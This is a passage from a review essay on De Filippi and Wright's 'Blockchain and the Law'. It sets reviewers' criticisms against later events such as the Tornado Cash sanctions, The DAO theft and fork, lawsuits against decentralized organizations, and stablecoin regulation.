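De Filippi and Wright never argue that blockchains are impossible to regulate. In the introduction to *Blockchain and the Law*, they say that these systems "will be harder to control and regulate" (p. 6) and that blockchains are unlikely to eliminate intermediaries altogether (p. 8). The conclusion states that blockchains do not end the rule of law (p. 208). Their 2015 article had already described blockchains as still regulatable (2015, p. 51). Even the passage that Roberts quotes, in which the rule of law "may eventually be replaced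 by a system of algorithmic governance", is a warning about what could happen if a government provides no protection. Many other things are hard to regulate but are regulated anyway, such as cash payments to builders.

The objection is stronger against the benefits that De Filippi and Wright promise. Most of their legal tools depend on finding a person or company with some power over the system. Users then have to trust that person or company, though smart contracts were meant to remove that need. A casino can't be unstoppable for its players if the state can control it, and De Filippi and Wright don't always acknowledge this in their enthusiastic early chapters.

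### The tools in use: Tornado Cash

The US government has tried several of these tools on Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum for concealing the source of cryptocurrency payments. On 8 August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned it, alleging that a North Korean hacking group had used it to launder stolen money. Americans could no longer legally deal with its smart contracts, and they risked liability even if they didn't know about the sanctions.

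Soon the project's website went down, its code disappeared from the hosting service GitHub, and police arrested one of its developers. But the contracts kept running, and they received more than $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024, nearly two years after the sanctions began, according to De Filippi and colleagues.

Pranksters soon exposed the problem with regulating users by sending small sums from Tornado Cash to the television host Jimmy Fallon and to Brian Armstrong, the head of the exchange Coinbase. Nobody can refuse an incoming payment on Ethereum, so on a strict reading of the sanctions, both men had dealt with a sanctioned entity.

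The sanctions also tested De Filippi's claim about miners, although Ethereum replaced its miners with validators on 15 September 2022. De Filippi and colleagues cite a count published 13 days later, in which at least 23 percent of Ethereum blocks complied with the sanctions. They say some validators may leave out sanctioned transactions just to look compliant, even where US law doesn't apply to them. Governments can evidently influence block producers, including some they have no authority over.

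But if one validator leaves out a payment, the next willing validator can include it. If a share *s* of blocks exclude the payment and validators take turns at random, it waits 1/(1 − *s*) blocks on average. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If 23 percent of blocks exclude the payment, the average wait rises from 12 seconds to about 16. At 80 percent it is a minute, and at 99 percent, 20 minutes. To ban a contract outright, validators holding most of the deposits would also have to reject other validators' blocks that contained forbidden payments. De Filippi was right that governments can use block producers to discriminate between transactions, but "ban" was too strong for what happened here.

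In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts, because they were not "property" under the sanctions statute. Property is something an owner can keep others from using, and nobody could keep anyone from using these contracts. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. De Filippi and Wright predicted something close to this case, in which a law written for property with an owner was applied to code without one. The ruling gives such code only limited protection, because the judges were interpreting a statute that Congress can rewrite.

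Separately, prosecutors pursued the developers, announcing charges against two of the founders, including Roman Storm, in August 2023. Two years later a federal jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. The conviction left the contracts' code unchanged, but it may well deter other developers, including those who write privacy tools for lawful users, from publishing some of their work.

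Prosecution is easier when somebody runs the service. Roman Sterlingov operated Bitcoin Fog, another service for obscuring where cryptocurrency came from. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld his conviction in September 2026. It found that the government had adequately tied his conduct to Washington and that the forensic evidence linking him to the service was reliable enough. Those are ordinary questions in a case about online crime, and the judges could answer them without deciding who, if anyone, owns a program that nobody can change.

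## What reviewers and legal scholars disputed, and the evidence since

Reviewers mostly liked *Blockchain and the Law*, but they disagreed about how balanced it was. Tyler Cowen, an economist who blogs at *Marginal Revolution*, recommended it to educated non-specialists in June 2018 and thought it free of hype. Roberts (2018), in *The Law of Blockchain*, called it "a fine, deeply-researched book" but noted that it had little case law, because blockchain disputes were only just reaching judges. Ann Sofie Cloots (2019), writing in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, found it more broad than deep, but not unduly optimistic, because De Filippi and Wright follow each benefit with its drawbacks. Quintais and colleagues found it enthusiastic about technology, sceptical of the state and centred on the United States, with no discussion of Europe's data protection law. Savirimuthu (2019) thought the book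 excellent but doubted that lex cryptographica would ever dominate, and suspected that De Filippi and Wright doubted it too.

### Is code a rival to law?

Zou objects that setting code against law misdescribes how people use contracts. If a tenant five years into a ten-year commercial lease can't pay the rent on time, the landlord may let her pay late, or forgo a few months' rent, to keep a good tenant. A smart contract that collects rent automatically removes that choice. Zou draws on the sociologist Karen Levy, who points out that people deliberately sign vague terms and ignore breaches for the sake of the relationship. On this view, code is one influence on a deal, alongside law, the market and the parties' relationship, and law works like insurance for when the relationship breaks down.

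Quintais and colleagues add that code often has no effect without the law. A blockchain may record that you own a house, but the record does little for you if no official will remove the person living there. De Filippi and Wright discuss how oracles bring facts onto a blockchain, but say much less about how a change on the blockchain takes effect outside it.

Zou reviews De Filippi and Wright's book alongside Kevin Werbach's *Blockchain and the New Architecture of Trust* (2019), which makes a related argument about trust. In an ordinary transaction you may have to trust the other party, an intermediary such as a bank, and whoever settles disputes. Blockchains are meant to replace all three with software. Werbach argues that users then need a reason to trust the software and the people who write it, and that law can help provide one because it has established procedures for making rules, enforcing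 them and correcting mistakes. Zou finds this convincing but says Werbach leaves open what would make privately written rules legitimate.

Yeung (2019), in *Regulation by Blockchain*, considers law stronger than code but expects their relationship to vary with what users want. If users want to evade the law, she predicts a game of "cat and mouse", in which authorities pursue exchanges and marketplaces while users look for new ways around them. US authorities, for example, closed Silk Road, an online market for illegal goods, but left Bitcoin alone. Companies may instead use a shared ledger to carry out ordinary contracts. The banking platform Corda lets them attach the written agreement to the program, and the agreement prevails if the two conflict. Yeung compares this relationship to a patriarchal marriage because its harmony depends on code being subordinate to law.

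Some people fall between these cases. They want to avoid the law's delays and costs but not its duties. Yeung's example is a pilot project in Brooklyn in which neighbours sold each other solar power. A smart contract can ensure that a neighbour pays for the electricity, but not that the wiring is safe. Yeung expects regulators to tolerate such projects uneasily while they are small, and argues that the state should step in when they harm outsiders.

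Bankruptcy shows how a private arrangement can harm outsiders. Suppose a company has $400,000 and owes ten creditors $100,000 each. If they rank equally, each should receive $40,000. But one creditor has a smart contract that pays it in full as soon as the company's balance falls below $500,000. That creditor gets $100,000, and the other nine share $300,000, or about $33,300 each. Together, the nine lose $60,000 because of code they never agreed to. Yeung takes the general problem from the legal scholar Philipp Paech.

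This is a good argument that law should prevail, but it doesn't show that law can. Yeung herself has serious doubts about whether states will find workable methods once users no longer need intermediaries. De Filippi and Wright share this worry, so they and Yeung disagree less than it seems.

### The theft from The DAO

In 2016 a theft from The DAO tested these views. The DAO was an investment fund whose token holders would vote on which projects to finance, and the start-up Slock.it had written its code. Rodrigues recounts in *Law and the Blockchain* that the token sale opened on 30 April and took in nearly 14 percent of all the ether, Ethereum's currency, then in existence. Under the terms of sale, the code would prevail over any conflicting description of it.

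The designers had worried that someone with 51 percent of the tokens could vote to take all the money, so they let any holder leave with their share by splitting off into a new "child" fund. The fatal bug was in this safeguard. The fund's program paid a departing member before updating the member's balance. Suppose the balance is 100 ether. The fund's program sends 100, but before it can reduce the balance to zero, the member's own program triggers another withdrawal. The balance still reads 100, so the fund's program sends another 100. After 30 rounds the member has 3,000 ether.

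On 17 June someone used this bug to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, into a child fund. In an open letter, a writer claiming to be that person denied that this was theft and said they had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the code. The DAO's own terms gave that argument some support.

The code also kept the ether in the child fund for 27 days, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. Yeung writes that they could do nothing, freeze the ether, or change the shared record so that the investors got their money back. In July they changed the record. Rodrigues reports that 85 to 89 percent of ether holders supported the change, but gives no turnout, so the figure may not reflect the views of most users. Some people refused to switch and kept the old record going as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. On 1 November 2018 a unit of its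 currency traded at $8.96, compared with $196.56 for ordinary ether.

People had therefore overridden the code, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no particular party can suspend it. Zou emphasizes the leadership of Ethereum's core developers, who had money at stake and no democratic procedure to follow. No court had ordered the change. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded a year later that the tokens were securities and that their sale had broken the law, but it took no enforcement action. Yeung says nobody knows whether any legal authority could have reversed the theft if Ethereum's users had not. The episode fits Zou's account best, because social pressure and money decided the outcome.

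Users cannot rely on such rescues. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled wallet software made by the company Parity, freezing more than 500,000 ether, then worth about $150 million. Ethereum's community never agreed to restore it. Most people who lose money to faulty code cannot recover it unless they can find someone to sue.

### Do decentralized organizations escape legal status?

Rodrigues starts from the fact that no contract covers everything. When an ordinary business faces something its contracts don't cover, a judge can apply a legal default rule. A fund that exists only on a blockchain has no "legal intervention point", her term for a place in the code where the judge's ruling could take effect.

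If the 500 people who pooled $1 million had registered a company, and it owed a supplier $1.5 million, they could lose the $1 million but would not owe the remaining $500,000. Without registration, US law generally treats them as a partnership because they co-own a business run for profit, so the supplier could pursue any of them for that $500,000. Rodrigues concludes that The DAO was such a partnership, whatever its founders called it.

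But the supplier first has to identify the members from their blockchain addresses, and the code gives the supplier no access to their personal accounts. A member's own creditors would have similar trouble breaking up the fund. The members therefore get much of the protection of a company without registering one. This supports De Filippi and Wright's argument more than most of the criticism does.

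The members also give up the law's help when something goes wrong, and some projects have tried to replace it. Aragon, which offered tools for running organizations on Ethereum, planned its own arbitration system, with appeals and a supreme court of nine judges. The founders of Tezos wanted token holders to vote on changes to its code so that it could avoid a split like Ethereum's. The project raised $232 million in 2017, and its founders then fell out over how to govern it.

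Rodrigues limits her claim to organizations whose organizers nobody can identify, and admits that fully autonomous businesses may always be "largely fanciful". When organizers are known, courts can apply the law to them, and US courts have since done so.

In 2021 the founders of bZeroX handed the company's trading platform to a group of token holders, later named Ooki DAO. They had suggested to users that this would put the platform beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, fined the company and its founders $250,000 and sued the group. It delivered the legal papers through the help-chat box on the group's website and a post in its online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this method of delivery and ruled that the regulator could sue Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association. The group never answered the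 lawsuit, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to close its website and pay $643,542, which the regulator would still have to collect. Because the group put up no defence, the judgment is limited evidence of how a contested case would end.

In the case against Lido DAO, defendants did appear in court. Lido pools ether for people who want to share in validators' rewards. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on its tokens, sued the group and four investment firms that held the tokens. In November 2024 another federal judge in California let most of the case proceed. The judge reasoned that Lido DAO was a general partnership if Samuels's allegations were true. Three of the firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, could be partners because they had allegedly helped to run it. The judge dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged that it did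 anything similar. The ruling was preliminary, but it shows that pseudonymity is weak protection for a group that takes money from well-known investors, because a claimant can identify and sue them.

Since 2021, Wyoming has let such groups register as limited liability companies if they keep an agent in the state to receive legal papers. A 2024 statute added a form of nonprofit association for groups of at least 100 members. The association can own property and go to court in its own name, and its members aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. It may do business but generally can't distribute profits to members. Token holders of Uniswap, one of the largest exchanges run by smart contracts, voted in 2025 to adopt this form. For a group with a large treasury, protecting members from personal liability can matter more than staying outside the law.

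### Was the book too speculative?

Zou complains that many of the book's examples are hypothetical. Quintais and colleagues make much the same complaint, though they accept that anyone writing about blockchains in 2018 had little evidence to work with. They also think De Filippi and Wright too readily assume that people will adopt the technology because it is efficient, when habit and history often keep institutions as they are.

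Evidence from land registration supports the sceptics. De Filippi and Wright imagine a global system of land titles in which property could change hands "in minutes". A project in Honduras raised early hopes because corrupt officials there had altered records to take other people's land, but Yeung notes that it appeared to have stalled. Georgia got further. It published digital fingerprints of its land titles on Bitcoin's blockchain so that anyone can detect a later change to a title, although the state agency still decides who owns what. In 2025 Bergen County, New Jersey, announced a plan to put about 370,000 property records on a blockchain under the county's control. Both schemes are useful safeguards against tampering, but they leave the registrar in place. De Filippi and Wright anticipated part of the problem, warning that registries are "only as good as the information they manage"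 (p. 114).

The record on payments is better, though not in the way De Filippi and Wright expected. They wrote that Bitcoin might complement or even replace ordinary payment systems in countries without stable currencies (p. 63). In 2019, Quintais and colleagues found no competitive blockchain service even for sending money home from abroad, which was slow and expensive by other means. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, but in January 2025 dropped the requirement that businesses accept it, as part of a deal with the International Monetary Fund. El Salvador is an imperfect test of their claim because it already used the US dollar.

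Stablecoins have done much better. By late 2025, about $300 billion of them were in circulation, and the money-transfer company Western Union had announced plans to issue its own. Much of that total is used to trade cryptocurrency, so it overstates their use in everyday payments. Stablecoins also depend on the kind of intermediary that Bitcoin was supposed to remove. A company holds the reserves, and the GENIUS Act, a US law signed in July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order.

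De Filippi and Wright's claim about securities law was hardly speculative. Rodrigues counts 235 public token sales in 2017, which raised $3.7 billion, and many of the sellers ignored the rules for selling shares. The comparison with copyright is less apt, because a person sharing songs could be anybody, whereas most token sellers were identifiable and wanted investors to know their names. The SEC had started bringing cases against them by the end of 2017.

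Later events have weakened Cloots's criticism that the book concentrated on Bitcoin and Ethereum at the expense of private blockchains, which companies were adopting at the time. In November 2022, Maersk and IBM announced that they would close TradeLens, their shared ledger for shipping, and the Australian stock exchange abandoned its plan to settle trades on a private blockchain. Permissionless blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum were probably both the better subject for a book about law and the harder kind to regulate.

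### The authors' later work

The theft from The DAO raised the question of who governs a blockchain when its rules produce a result that people won't accept. De Filippi took up this question with Wessel Reijers, Morshed Mannan and others in *Now the Code Runs Itself* (2018), which compares rules written into a blockchain with the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's idea of law as a self-contained system. Kelsen's critic Carl Schmitt objected that private interests could combine to capture such a system. The article argues that blockchains have the same weakness, and uses The DAO to illustrate what can go wrong when people leave governing to the code.

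De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers then examined blockchain's relationship with the state in *The alegality of blockchain technology* (2022). They borrow "alegality" from the philosopher Hans Lindahl, who uses it for conduct that doesn't fit a legal system's existing division between lawful and unlawful, and so forces the system to decide where its boundaries are. Tornado Cash, whose contracts have no owner, is a good example. Alegality is a more careful idea than "order without law", because the law can change in response, and code and law need not compete.

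OpenLaw, a company Wright co-founded, launched The LAO in 2020 to invest in blockchain start-ups, as The DAO had planned to do. Its members vote and move money through smart contracts, but the fund is a Delaware limited liability company, which gives them protection from personal liability that The DAO's investors lacked. It accepts only investors who meet US tests of wealth or income, and it limits its membership to about a hundred because a larger fund of this kind might have to register with the SEC as an investment company.
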